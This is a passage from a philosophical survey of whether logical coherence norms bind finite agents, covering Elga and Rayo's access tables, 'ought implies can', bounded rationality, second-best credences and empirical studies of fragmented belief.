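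A finite agent may be able to approximate coherence without achieving it. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* concedes that its method for deriving credences is intractable in general, but defends the ideal theory as a guide to finding approximations.

### Obvious steps to conclusions that are not obvious

A norm that requires limited agents to respect only *obvious* logical relations may be the right one for them, but it is harder to formulate than it sounds, as Elga and Rayo (2021) show in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*.

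They begin with John Watson, who has to solve a difficult logic problem by noon or Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb. Seconds before noon, Watson notices that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within reach. Clearly Watson may look at it. But standard decision theory assigns him credence 1 in every logical truth, including the solution, so it implies that he would gain nothing by looking. If we dropped the demand for coherence altogether, Watson would be allowed to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

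So we want a requirement somewhere in between. Write $q(A)$ for the agent's credence in a sentence $A$, without assuming that these credences are coherent. Elga and Rayo say that $q$ *respects* an entailment from $A$ to $B$ when

$$q(A) \le q(B).$$

Now take a long calculation with 51 lines, $A_1$ to $A_{51}$, in which each line obviously entails the next. Suppose Watson has credence 0.95 in the first line. To respect the first step, he needs a credence of at least 0.95 in the second line. To respect the next step, his credence in the third line must be at least as high as in the second, so it must also be at least 0.95. Carrying on in this way gives

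$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_{51}),$$

and therefore $q(A_1) \le q(A_{51})$. Watson has to be at least 95% confident of the last line, even if nobody could see at a glance that it follows from the first. By respecting every obvious entailment, he has been forced to respect one that isn't obvious.

The proof assumes only one thing about Watson, that he has a single credence in each sentence. It also assumes that obvious steps can add up to something that isn't obvious. Hoek, discussing all-or-nothing belief, points out that this need not happen if we choose the steps narrowly enough. Going from "$p$ and $q$" to "$p$" may take no effort, and by repeating that kind of step we only reach parts of what we started with. But a requirement limited to such steps would leave out most of what people find obvious, including the step from "$p$, and if $p$ then $q$" to "$q$".

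Another way out is to allow a little slack. Let Watson's credence fall by up to 0.01 at each step:

$$q(A_{k+1}) \ge q(A_k) - 0.01.$$

Over 50 steps Watson's credence may fall by 0.5, from 0.95 to 0.45, so the rule now barely constrains his credence in the last line. Yet after 20 steps he still needs a credence of at least 0.75, though he may have no idea that the 21st line follows from the first. Allowing a larger fall at each step would help, but it would also permit larger errors in one-step inferences. Suppose a conclusion five steps away is already hard to see. To let Watson give it a credence of 0.1, we would have to allow a fall of 0.17 at each step. He could then be 17 percentage points more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny".

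Slack is also an inaccurate description of how people respond to a calculation. Watson may accept each step without losing any confidence when someone takes him through it line by line, but have no idea whether the last line is true when asked about it without the earlier steps. One fixed set of credences can't fit both reactions, so Elga and Rayo give an agent several credence functions, each for different circumstances.

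### Four kinds of inability

Some demands are impossible for any finite agent, such as storing every consequence of a belief or having a method that settles every question of consistency in first-order logic. Filling in a truth table for 138 propositions is a finite task, but no agent in our universe could complete it. We should be more careful about calling it impossible to check whether 138 propositions are consistent, since there might be a shorter way to do it.

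Other demands are *impossible for this design*, although a differently built agent could meet them. Cherniak reports that human short-term memory holds about six items and that people can reason only from what is in it. In his example, Jones proves that $a = b$ and later that $b = c$ during a long derivation. He still believes both, but he isn't thinking of them together, so he can't tell whether $a = c$. With a larger working memory, he might have seen that it does at once. Writing things down can partly make up for such a limit, so what counts as the design depends on whether we include the agent's tools.

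Watson's problem would *take too long now*. Experienced logicians need hours to solve it, and he has seconds. With a free afternoon he might have solved it himself, so his inability depends on the deadline and on what else he needs to do.

Joe's sum is *merely not yet done*. He can multiply thirteen by twelve whenever he likes.

A person may be able to fix a single conflict among their beliefs without being able to avoid every conflict. Lewis could have corrected his mistake, because comparing three beliefs about Princeton takes a minute. But someone with just a thousand beliefs has 166,167,000 sets of three to compare, which would take more than five years at one per second without sleep.

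## Does inability release an agent from a coherence norm?

Nobody can compare every three of a thousand beliefs, or believe everything that follows from them. Perhaps, then, nobody has to. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, sets out this reasoning in order to resist it. In his version it is an objection to the demand for logical omniscience, which he defends, but the argument has the same form for any coherence norm:

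1. If a coherence norm binds an agent, she ought to comply with it.
2. If she ought to comply with it, she can comply with it.
3. No finite agent can comply with it.
4. So no coherence norm binds a finite agent.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to avoid it has to reject a premise.

### What finite agents can't do

No finite agent can comply with closure. The other norms are not quite impossible to meet. Anyone willing to give up nearly all their opinions can be consistent, and Nadia made her credences coherent by using a sample of truth-table rows, though those credences didn't properly reflect complicated evidence. The complaint about these norms is that compliance requires giving up too much.

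Even if nobody can avoid every inconsistency, Lewis may still have been required to fix the one about Princeton, which took only a minute. Similarly, a doctor who can't answer all the letters on her desk today may still be at fault for ignoring the urgent one. Being unable to avoid every inconsistency would excuse us from avoiding any of them only if coherence were a single task that we either complete or are excused from.

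Dividing the task into many small ones also raises a problem. Lewis could have compared any three of his beliefs. If he ought to have checked each set of three, and if someone who ought to do each of several things ought to do all of them, then he ought to have made millions of comparisons, which he could not have done. Defenders of "ought implies can" therefore have to reject one of these two assumptions.

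### Beliefs we can't help

"Ought implies can" is most convincing when it concerns physical action. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground. Beth can't lift the truck, so it seems false that she ought to lift it, though perhaps she ought to phone for help.

Belief is different, because we rarely choose what to believe. You couldn't make yourself believe that Nassau Street is in Paris, even if someone offered you a fortune to do it. Yet we judge one another's beliefs all the time. William Alston argued in 1988 that, because we lack this control, we should stop thinking of justified belief as a matter of doing one's duty. Richard Feldman argued that there are things we ought to believe even if we can't control our beliefs, just as a teacher ought to explain things clearly even if she isn't able to.

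Feldman and Earl Conee had earlier argued that some standards lie beyond normal human limits. The encyclopedia describes one of their cases, in which Belinda has strong evidence that her son committed a crime but finds it too disturbing to assess. It still seems that she ought to believe he is guilty. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) describes an even more stubborn belief. People with somatoparaphrenia are convinced that one of their limbs belongs to somebody else, and when faced with proof that it is theirs, they invent elaborate stories about its supposed owner. They can't form the right belief, but they still seem clearly irrational.

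These examples don't show that "ought" never implies "can". Carr points out that the patient can think about limbs and about what belongs to him, so he has all the ingredients of the belief "this is my limb", and in that sense he can believe it. Other people with Belinda's evidence could reach the right conclusion. But no finite agent, however healthy, could believe every consequence of its beliefs. The examples are good evidence that one person's inability isn't enough to release that person from a norm, but they leave open whether an inability that everyone shares would be.

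At least one kind of standard can remain in place even when everyone is unable to meet it. In *The Permissible Norm of Truth and "Ought Implies Can"*, Wei (2019) takes "can" to require the ability and the opportunity to do something. The ancient Greeks had no opportunity to stop believing that the morning star and the evening star were different bodies, because their best evidence supported that belief. Wei argues that if "ought" implies "can", it isn't even true that we ought never to believe falsehoods.

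Wei mentions one way out, which is to treat truth as a good feature that a belief may lack through no failure of the believer. On this view, the Greeks were mistaken but did nothing wrong. We can say the same about coherence. If a norm can bind someone as what Steinberger calls an evaluation, without requiring her to do anything, then the first premise of the argument for release is false.

### One ranking and different limits

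Carr accepts that "ought" implies "can" in a sense, and still denies the conclusion. Her account builds on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory of words like "ought" and "must". According to Kratzer, the context supplies a ranking of possibilities from better to worse, and also some circumstances that the speakers treat as fixed. Write $C$ for the set of possibilities compatible with those circumstances. Then

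$$\text{"ought } \varphi\text{" is true when } \varphi \text{ holds in all the best possibilities in } C.$$

Suppose Kerry's library books are due at 6:00. It is 5:40 and she is an hour away. She ought to return them by 6:00, but given where she is, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true. We evaluate each by ranking possibilities according to the library's rules, but for the second we treat her lateness as fixed, which removes the best possibilities from $C$.

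Carr thinks we evaluate beliefs in the same way, using one ranking of states of mind from better to worse. Ideal evaluation holds none of our cognitive limits fixed, while ordinary evaluation holds some fixed, such as limited memory. So you ought never to lose evidence, but if you have forgotten some, your credences ought to fit what you remember.

The best possibilities always come from $C$, so whatever ought to happen can happen, in the sense of "can" that goes with $C$. Whether the argument for release works therefore depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold human memory and speed fixed throughout, it works, and it shows that we needn't be fully coherent *given those limits*. If we hold nothing about our minds fixed, we can be coherent in the matching sense, and the third premise is false. The argument fails if it uses our limits to show that we can't comply and then concludes that there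 is no requirement even when those limits are ignored.

But this is a theory of what "ought" means, and it easily generates strange oughts. If we hold nothing about Beth's muscles fixed, she ought to lift the truck. That sentence may be meaningful, but nobody has any use for it. We still need a reason to care about an "ought" that ignores the limits of our minds.

### Whether the ideal is worth describing

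Carr discusses three objections to studying ideally rational thinkers. The first is that philosophers who call everyone irrational have changed the subject, since we ordinarily call many people rational. She replies that both kinds of evaluation use the same ranking. The second is that "ought" implies "can", and she replies by distinguishing senses of "can". The third is that the project is pointless, because a standard everyone fails doesn't separate careful thinkers from conspiracy theorists.

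Part of Carr's reply to the third is that a library has rules for people who have already broken its rules. You should return your books on time; if you don't, you should pay the fine; and if you don't do that either, you should answer the collection agency's calls. There may be backup norms for imperfect thinkers too. A sceptic can say that only the backup norms then matter to us. Carr considers a similar remark that Amartya Sen made about political ideals, that a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world.

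She answers that the lower part of the ranking depends on convention and context, and only the top depends on neither. A standard is conventional in her sense if people coordinate on it and another would have served them just as well, as with driving on the left. She thinks the purpose of calling people rational or irrational is to encourage reliable habits of thought, so that we can trust what others tell us. For that we need shared standards, and the choice among them is arbitrary in several places.

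One person may need to see 19 quokkas with black noses before being 80% confident that all quokkas have black noses, while another needs to see 23. Neither can show that their standard is the better way to reach the truth. Because people are limited, they can use only a few of the infinitely many valid rules of deduction, and different sets of rules might be equally powerful. A community can coordinate only on a fairly simple set.

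Carr illustrates this with an example borrowed from Sinan Dogramaci, in which a fictional version of the mathematician Lagrange jumps straight from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, but most of us would call it a lucky guess. Human limits can make a standard stricter as well as looser, because they can rule out reasoning that an ideal thinker would be allowed to use.

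Carr also thinks the choice of which limits to hold fixed looks arbitrary. We make allowances for small memories and slow thinking, but not for people's inflated opinions of their own driving. Both kinds of limit are widespread, and people can improve on both with effort. We also ignore differences between individuals. Jeff Bezos may have a duty that the rest of us don't have to give away $123 billion, because he is able to. But we make no comparable allowance for someone especially prone to delusions.

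This case for the ideal is stronger for coherence norms than for other norms, because no convention determines whether two beliefs contradict each other, or whether an agent's credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. The disagreement about quokkas, by contrast, could arise between thinkers with unlimited memory and speed, and Carr grants that some theories of ideal rationality may turn out to be partly conventional.

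### The case for limits

In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad argues that cognitive limits affect what it is rational to think, just as physical limits affect what it is rational to do. Time and effort matter too. You may be able to walk from Oxford to London, but it could be irrational to do so when there is a train. Careful reasoning also takes time and attention, and a quick rule that uses only part of the evidence is often nearly as accurate as a thorough one, for much less effort. Sometimes the quick rule is more accurate, because a complicated rule is more likely to treat accidents in the data as real patterns.

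Thorstad distinguishes two ways of disagreeing with people who study ideal rationality. On the weak reading, bounded and ideal rationality are different kinds of assessment, and we need both. On the strong reading, there is only one kind of rationality, and it depends on our limits. We don't recognise a second kind of rational action for people who can lift trucks, and on this reading we have no more reason to recognise a second kind of rational thought for thinkers without our limits. Thorstad leans towards the strong reading but leaves the weak one open.

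He also denies that bounded standards have to be conventional, since we could say that people should use the most accurate methods available to them, whatever anyone else does. Hughes, in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, likewise bases non-ideal rationality on reliability, and so rejects the view that its standards are mere social conventions.

To decide which limits count, Thorstad borrows the idea of a *cognitive architecture*, the features of a mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. The capacity of your working memory is part of your architecture, but its current contents aren't. So we should make allowances for a small working memory, but not automatically for forgetting your partner's birthday. We also shouldn't make allowances for delusional reasoning or overconfidence about driving, because people with the same architecture can think better than that.

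This gives sensible answers in most cases, but delusions are harder to handle. Suppose an injury has permanently damaged the system by which a patient recognises his own body. Thorstad says we should hold fixed the architecture of the particular agent, and the damage looks like a lasting feature of the patient's mind, so he seems to be released from the norm after all. We could avoid this by using the architecture of a typical human instead, but we would then face Carr's complaint about ignoring individual differences, because we would need to explain why typical abilities matter more than the patient's own.

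The point about time and effort is easier to accept, and it is compatible with treating coherence norms as evaluations. If Joe has more urgent things to do than multiply thirteen by twelve, he is right not to multiply, but that doesn't affect whether his opinions about the eggs fit together. On one version of Thorstad's view, a person's inquiry may have been fully rational even if the resulting belief isn't, because only a wasteful method would have avoided the mistake.

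### Why logic and not everything else

Smithies also distinguishes ordinary standards of rationality, which take human limits into account, from ideal standards, which ignore those limits and require logical omniscience. Richard Foley objected that if we ignore our limits, there is no reason to stop at logical omniscience. Knowing every fact about the world would be an ideal too, and nobody thinks rationality requires it.

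Carr answers that a requirement to believe every truth would defeat itself. If you are uncertain about some truth $p$, you would have to believe both $p$ and that you are uncertain about $p$. As soon as you complied, the second belief would be false.

Smithies relies partly on an example from David Christensen. Kelly knows that a grizzly cub is nearby and how dangerous it is to be near one, but she fails to connect the two facts. Cherry also knows about the danger, but doesn't know that Kelly is near a cub. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen says that eliminating every mistake like Kelly's would, in the limit, produce logical omniscience.

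Kelly's mistake is a single step from the truth, so it may differ in kind from missing a theorem whose proof has ten thousand steps. The chain of obvious steps that Elga and Rayo describe gives Christensen some support against this objection. Someone who has a credence in every line, and is more confident of the first than of the last, must be more confident of some line than of the next. Their larger failure therefore includes a one-step mistake like Kelly's. But most people who have missed a theorem have never considered most of the steps in between, so it is harder to find Kelly's mistake in them.

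### An obligation that can be outweighed

In place of two standards, De Benedetto and Marra (2024), in *Logical norms as defeasible obligations*, propose a single set of obligations that can outweigh one another. A *prima facie* obligation is one that counts towards what you ought to do but doesn't always settle it. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and come across someone who needs to get to hospital, you ought, all things considered, to break the promise. In their view, logic always gives us prima facie obligations to believe what follows from our beliefs and to avoid inconsistency. We also have prima facie obligations to save time, memory and effort. "Ought implies can" applies only to the final verdict:

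$$O_{\text{all things considered}}(\varphi) \rightarrow \text{can}(\varphi).$$

If nobody can believe all the consequences of their beliefs, it isn't true that they ought to, all things considered, but they still have a prima facie obligation to do so.

This describes Joe well, since he has some reason to do the sum and better reasons to do something else. It is less convincing when compliance is impossible. You could have kept your promise about lunch, and the emergency outweighed it. But nothing needs to outweigh an obligation to believe infinitely many things, because nobody could meet it. W. D. Ross, whose terminology De Benedetto and Marra follow, also noticed that we normally feel some compunction about an obligation we have had to set aside. Yet nobody feels any about failing to believe that either Nassau Street is in Princeton or the moon is made of cheese.

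### Two bridge principles

Another approach is to weaken the norm until people can comply with it. John MacFarlane introduced the term *bridge principle* for a rule that connects facts about logic with norms for belief. Such rules can differ in strength, in scope, and in whether they tell people what to believe or only what not to disbelieve. Some apply only if the agent is aware of the logical fact.

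Joe's case shows why awareness matters. Let $p$ be his belief that the box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs, and let $q$ be that it holds 156 eggs. A customer has just asked him whether $q$ is true. Here are two possible principles:

- **Fact:** if $p$ entails $q$ and Joe is considering $q$, he ought not to believe $p$ without believing $q$.
- **Awareness:** if Joe *believes* that $p$ entails $q$ and is considering $q$, he ought not to believe $p$ without believing $q$.

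According to the first principle, Joe has fallen short as soon as the customer asks, before he has had time to multiply. The second requires nothing of him until he has multiplied. That seems fairer, but it also lets him comply by never multiplying. And if he multiplies wrongly and gets 146, the second principle forbids him to believe $p$ without believing that there are 146 eggs.

MacFarlane objected to making the norm depend on what people recognise, because we study logic partly to find out how we ought to revise the beliefs we have now. If we had no such obligations until we learned the logic, we could escape them by staying ignorant.

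The two principles needn't compete. The first is plausible as an evaluation of Joe's beliefs, which don't yet include an answer they entail. Something like the second is more plausible as advice, because Joe can follow it. De Benedetto and Marra object that such principles mix questions of logic with questions of what is feasible, but advice has to take account of both.

### Excuse or exemption

If inability does let someone off, it could give her either an *excuse*, which means that she broke the norm but isn't to blame, or an *exemption*, which means that the norm didn't apply to her. A driver whose speedometer has failed may have an excuse for speeding, while an ambulance driver on an emergency call is exempt from the speed limit.

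Nadia had credence 0.6 in each of two mathematical statements that couldn't both be true, and the proof of this was too long for anyone to check. Suppose someone finds a short proof and shows it to her. If her inability had exempted her from the norm, her credences became faulty only when she saw the proof, whereas if it had only excused her, they were faulty all along. The second description is more natural, because neither her credences nor their inaccuracy has changed.

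An exemption makes more sense for directives, since nobody could have given Nadia useful advice about the conflict yesterday. So she may have been exempt from any instruction to fix her credences, and may also have been excused from blame for them.

### When getting closer makes things worse

If full coherence is out of reach, getting as close to it as we can may not be best. Economists call the general problem the *problem of the second best*. When you can't meet one condition of an ideal, meeting the others may leave you worse off. Daoust's *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality* gives an everyday example. Ideally you would visit your grandmother on Sunday and call her beforehand to say you are coming. If you aren't going to visit, calling to say that you are only makes things worse.

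He also gives an example with credences, retold here as a story. A school admits 60% of its applicants by lottery. A mother knows this, but she can't be less than 80% confident that her son will get in. She is free to choose her credence that he won't. The best credences would be 0.6 and 0.4. Since she can't have both, should she choose 0.2, which would make her coherent, or 0.4, which fits the evidence?

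We can compare the options by their expected Brier scores, using the known chance of 60%. If $a$ is her credence that he gets in and $b$ is her credence that he doesn't, the expected score is

$$0.6(1-a)^2 + 0.4a^2 + 0.4(1-b)^2 + 0.6b^2.$$

With $a = 0.8$, the first two terms come to 0.28. If $b = 0.2$, the last two also come to 0.28, for a total of 0.56. If $b = 0.4$, they come to 0.24, for a total of 0.52. Lower scores are better, so she does better by being incoherent.

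| Credence he gets in | Credence he doesn't | Sum | Expected score | Available to her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.48 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.53 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.56 | Yes |

In Daoust's version the agent can be coherent but can't match her evidence. A small change makes coherence impossible too. Suppose the mother also can't bring her credence in rejection below 0.3, which rules out the last row. The closest she can then get to coherence is 0.8 and 0.3, which is still worse than 0.8 and 0.4.

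This is consistent with Joyce's result that every incoherent set of credences is dominated by a coherent one. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would score better than the mother's 0.8 and 0.4 whether or not her son gets in, but she can't reach them. When Nadia reduced both of her credences from 0.6 to 0.55, she moved them straight towards the nearest coherent pair, which improves the score whatever happens. The mother can change only one of her credences. Lowering it improves her score if her son gets in but worsens it by more if he doesn't, and the lottery makes the second outcome likely enough that the expected loss outweighs the expected gain.

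The mother's state of mind is peculiar, because if she really is 80% confident that he will get in, then 0.2 looks to her like the right credence in his not getting in. The philosopher Alex Worsnip thinks that people who are fully aware of such a conflict are disposed to give up one of the attitudes, and that we should treat incoherent combinations as off-limits when we deliberate. Daoust replies that someone who knows she is stuck with a bad credence can choose the other one to limit the damage. This reply is plausible if the mother's confidence is like a fear of flying, which she can't get rid of but can plan around, but less so if she still relies on it as her estimate of the chances.

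### Which disagreements are about "ought"

Carr and Smithies would say that Nadia's mathematical credences fall short of an ideal standard, and De Benedetto and Marra would say that she hasn't met an obligation that other considerations outweigh. On his weak reading, Thorstad could agree that her credences fall short of the ideal and add that she thought as well as she could. They can all accept that her credences are less accurate than they might be, that she isn't to blame, and that she shouldn't have spent her life looking for the proof. Here they disagree mostly about how to use the words "ought" and "rational".

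The strong reading is harder to classify. If it only reserves the word "rational" for standards that people can meet, it is a proposal about language. If it means that nothing is wrong with Nadia's credences, it is a substantive claim, and her guaranteed inaccuracy counts against it.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "ought". One is whether there is a principled way to choose which limits count, which helps decide whether the patient who disowns his limb is irrational or only unlucky. Another is whether someone who misses a remote theorem has made the same kind of mistake as Kelly. A third is whether the ideal can guide people who will never reach it. In the mother's case, the lottery's admission rate and a measure of accuracy together make 0.8 and 0.4 better than 0.8 and 0.2, and she would choose worse if she aimed at coherence instead.

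## Do coherence norms bind a compartmentalised mind?

Lewis missed the contradiction among his three beliefs about Princeton because he relied on different ones in different places, and for some time he never thought of all three together. Other contradictions stay hidden because there are too many combinations of beliefs to check.

A compartmentalised mind seems to have another kind of inability, since it may never be able to notice that two of its compartments disagree. Lai, discussing the preface paradox, took the consistency norm to presuppose a unified mind. If he is right, the norm didn't bind Lewis, and it probably doesn't bind anybody else. Whether he is right depends partly on what the compartments are and how firmly they keep beliefs apart.

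### Having information without using it

Lucille has seen *The Sound of Music*. If someone asks her to name the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. If they ask whether the name is Gretl, she says yes, of course. Egan asks how confident Lucille was that the name was Gretl before anyone questioned her. A high credence explains why she says yes, but not why she couldn't produce the name. A low credence explains why she couldn't produce the name, but not why she says yes. A middling credence would lead us to expect a hesitant answer both times.

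Aronowitz (2023), reviewing the essay collection *The Fragmented Mind*, objects that the two questions require different information, because the second supplies the name. That is true, and someone who remembered only that the name began with a G could do quite well on the second question. But Lucille would presumably have said no to "Heidi", so her confidence must come largely from her own memory.

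Egan's other example avoids this problem. A friend of his was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power went out. The friend decided to go upstairs and check email on the computer instead, flipped the switch, and felt foolish when nothing happened. To explain the trip upstairs, we have to say the friend believed the computer would work. But the friend also knew that computers need electricity and that a power cut affects the whole house, and would have said so if asked.

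Egan argues that it doesn't help to describe such people with a single belief state that is allowed to be inconsistent. It isn't clear how someone would act on a contradictory map of Princeton, and in any case Lewis didn't act confused. On the street he acted as if he had one consistent picture of the town, and on the train as if he had another. So the problem comes from using only one belief state, whether or not it is consistent.

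Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed in the 1980s that a person can have several belief states, called *fragments*, each of which is consistent and guides behaviour in different situations. On this view, Lewis had one fragment in which both the street and the railway ran east-west, and another in which both ran north-south. Both fragments included the belief that they were parallel, so it was always available to him.

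Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer, and the philosopher Seth Yalcin suggests thinking of an atlas instead. In Yalcin's theory, what a person believes is relative to a question, which divides the possibilities according to its answers. "Is it Gretl?" divides them in two, while "What is the name?" has a separate answer for every name. Lucille could have settled the first question without settling the second.

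A person can also use two fragments of their beliefs at once. Egan adapts a case of Stalnaker's in which Ron plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. So we have to say which tasks each fragment guides, and when.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo build a decision theory on this idea. Suppose a crossword solver has to put four letters in front of "MT" to make an English word, and gives up. She can use and spell "dreamt" correctly in an essay, and she would say yes if someone asked her whether it ends in MT, but she doesn't think of the word when she needs it for the puzzle.

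An *access table* lists kinds of situation in which an agent has to choose, which Elga and Rayo call *choice conditions*, and pairs each with a credence function. Here are two rows of the solver's table, with illustrative numbers:

| Choice condition | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind | 0.99 |
| Working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind | 0.05 |

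Each row is probabilistically coherent. The choice rule is that an agent in condition $c$ should do whatever has the highest expected value according to $P_c$, the credence function in that row. Suppose a right answer wins £10 and a wrong one costs £1. With "dreamt" in mind, filling in D-R-E-A is worth

$$0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 1 = 9.89$$

pounds on average. Without it in mind, the same letters are worth $0.05 \times 10 - 0.95 \times 1 = -0.45$, so she should leave the squares blank. An agent with a unified mind has only one row, and for that agent the rule is the ordinary one.

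Bjerring and Tang (2023) point out in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that the low number in the second row is odd. In a coherent row, a credence of 0.05 in a claim goes with a credence of 0.95 in its negation, but someone who can't think of a word isn't confident that there is no such word. Elga and Rayo reply that we shouldn't read a person's beliefs off a single row, which describes only what she can use at a given moment. On their view, the solver's beliefs depend on how the whole table disposes her to behave, and she behaves in most respects like someone who knows the word.

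The table also lets Elga and Rayo escape from their own argument about chains of obvious steps, which assumed that Watson has a single credence in each line. With a table, they can require him to respect each obvious step only in the rows where he has the relevant sentences in mind. For example,

$$P_c(A \text{ and } B) \le P_c(A)$$

has to hold whenever he is attending to both $A$ and $B$. No row has to include all 50 steps, so Watson can be logically competent without being certain of the last line.

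Competence in this sense is a requirement on the whole table. Gottlob Frege understood the logical system he had invented, but he didn't see that it led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him. Every obvious inference in the system was somewhere in Frege's table, but no row combined the ones that produce the contradiction until Russell's letter added one.

An agent can break this requirement even though every row is coherent. The rows are coherent about *situations*, and a sentence can be true in a situation because its words mean something unusual there. A row can therefore give "it is sunny and windy" a higher credence than "it is sunny" by allowing for situations in which "and" doesn't work as it does in English. The requirement forbids this when both sentences are in mind.

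If anything, the simple version of the requirement is still too strict. Elga and Rayo credit Sinan Dogramaci with the example of a poker player who wonders whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The player has a credence of $4/52$ in an ace, $13/52$ in a heart and $1/52$ in the ace of hearts. Under the requirement, the player's credence in "an ace or a heart" must then be exactly $16/52$, but a reasonable person might not have done the sum.

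### Where logical omniscience comes back

Bjerring and Tang argue that the table doesn't solve the problem of logical omniscience, because the problem recurs within each row. Suppose a first-year logic student knows, in one compartment, a few premises and the general rule that if "A" and "if A then B" are true, "B" is true. A possible situation is compatible with what she knows only if the premises and the rule hold in it, so whatever follows by one use of the rule is true in all those situations. The same reasoning applies to every further use of the rule. On this account, then, she knows everything that follows from her premises by the rule, including conclusions that no student would ever reach.

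We could avoid this by dividing her mind further, so that she never has the premises and the rule in the same compartment. But then she might know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, and still not conclude that it has many fountains. That gives up the basic competence that the table was meant to secure.

Elga and Rayo could instead say that in any row the student has only particular applications of the rule, for the sentences she is attending to, as in their simple model. Bjerring and Tang answer that logic students plainly know the general rule, and that a model that implies otherwise is a bad model of them.

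This is a serious problem for the claim that compartments explain all logical ignorance, and a simpler example raises the same problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a bad chess player who knows the rules, sees where the pieces are, takes account of both, and still chooses the worse of two moves. He has all the information but hasn't worked out what follows from it. Joe has the same kind of difficulty with thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs.

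Egan's friend and Lewis are better cases for the theory, because each would have seen the conflict almost at once if the relevant beliefs had come to mind together. Neither had failed at a difficult calculation. Cases like these are enough for the argument that coherence norms don't bind divided minds.

### Whether the compartments are real

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments explains nothing, even in Lewis's case. Fragmentation theorists seem to offer a law that if you believe something, you will act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But to call a fragment active is just to say that it guides what you do. The law then amounts to the triviality that when you are disposed to act as if something is true, you are disposed to act as if it is true.

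A weaker law would be that people act on each of their beliefs in *some* circumstances. Norby objects that this doesn't distinguish believing something from going along with it. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you talk as if it were to avoid interrupting her.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, agree that a table with a new row for every occasion would only list what a person does, and they want as few rows as will give a systematic description. They describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. A table with one row for recognising faces and one for describing them predicts that she will pick a thin, bearded man from the next line-up, and it would be wrong if she picked a clean-shaven one. This answers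 the charge of triviality, at least for tables with few rows, but it doesn't help with the case of the man with the gold tooth.

The other possible answer to Norby is that people do store beliefs in separate fragments. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) defend this view in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, and suggest that people file information mainly under the setting in which they learned it. When a belief and its negation are in the same fragment, the conflict automatically starts revision, but it needn't when they are in different fragments.

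One of their main pieces of evidence is a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Johnson and Seifert. Participants read thirteen messages about an invented warehouse fire. In the fifth, they read that the room where the fire started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and in the sixth, they read a correction withdrawing this. Ten minutes later, 90% of those who had seen the correction still mentioned the paint or the gas when answering questions about the fire. When asked why the fire had spread so quickly, one said that oil fires are hard to put out. Yet over 90% of those who had seen the correction remembered it when asked about it directly.

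Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original message and the correction, and used whichever one the question brought to mind. This is plausible, but the participants may instead have been offering the only cause anyone had mentioned, without quite believing in it. Norby distinguishes believing something from going along with it, and the experiment doesn't show which the participants were doing.

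More evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, experimenters ring the bell without giving food until the dog stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. Similar effects occur in people and can survive as many as 160 rounds of unlearning. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain these effects by supposing that training in the second room created a new record and left the old one untouched. They leave open whether these records are beliefs or mere associations.

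The psychologists Vul and Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. If people had used everything they knew the first time, a second guess should only have added noise. Bendaña and Mandelbaum take the result to show that the two guesses drew on partly different information.

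In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo doubted that guesses like these count as beliefs, and looked for contradictions in what people already believed. They gave 500 American adults sets of three related questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Some participants answered in that order and others in reverse, so that they thought about mammals in general before any question about whales. Participants could always answer "I don't know", an option meant to discourage guessing.

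In the order that kept the relevant knowledge out of mind, 20.5% of participants contradicted themselves, compared with 8% in the other order. When participants then saw their three answers together, those who had contradicted themselves were more likely to ask to change something. About 70% of all participants who asked for a change picked an answer responsible for a contradiction.

Sommer and Lombrozo think these contradictions can be explained without compartments. Nobody can check all their beliefs against each other, so we should expect many contradictions to remain until the beliefs involved happen to come to mind together. Their results and those of Bendaña and Mandelbaum support the claim that which beliefs people can use depends on the situation, but are weaker evidence that people store beliefs separately. This matters for the coherence norm because beliefs that someone hasn't yet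 compared are easier to bring together than beliefs held in separate compartments.

### The argument for an exemption

Egan says that philosophers have paid little attention to how we should evaluate divided minds, and lists Cristina Borgoni and Yalcin among the few who have. One argument for exempting such minds from the consistency norm starts from the plausible premise that the norm applies only to beliefs a thinker can bring together. Nobody is at fault because her beliefs contradict a stranger's. A thinker can't bring together beliefs in separate compartments either, so the norm applies only within a compartment or, if we follow Lai, only to minds without compartments.

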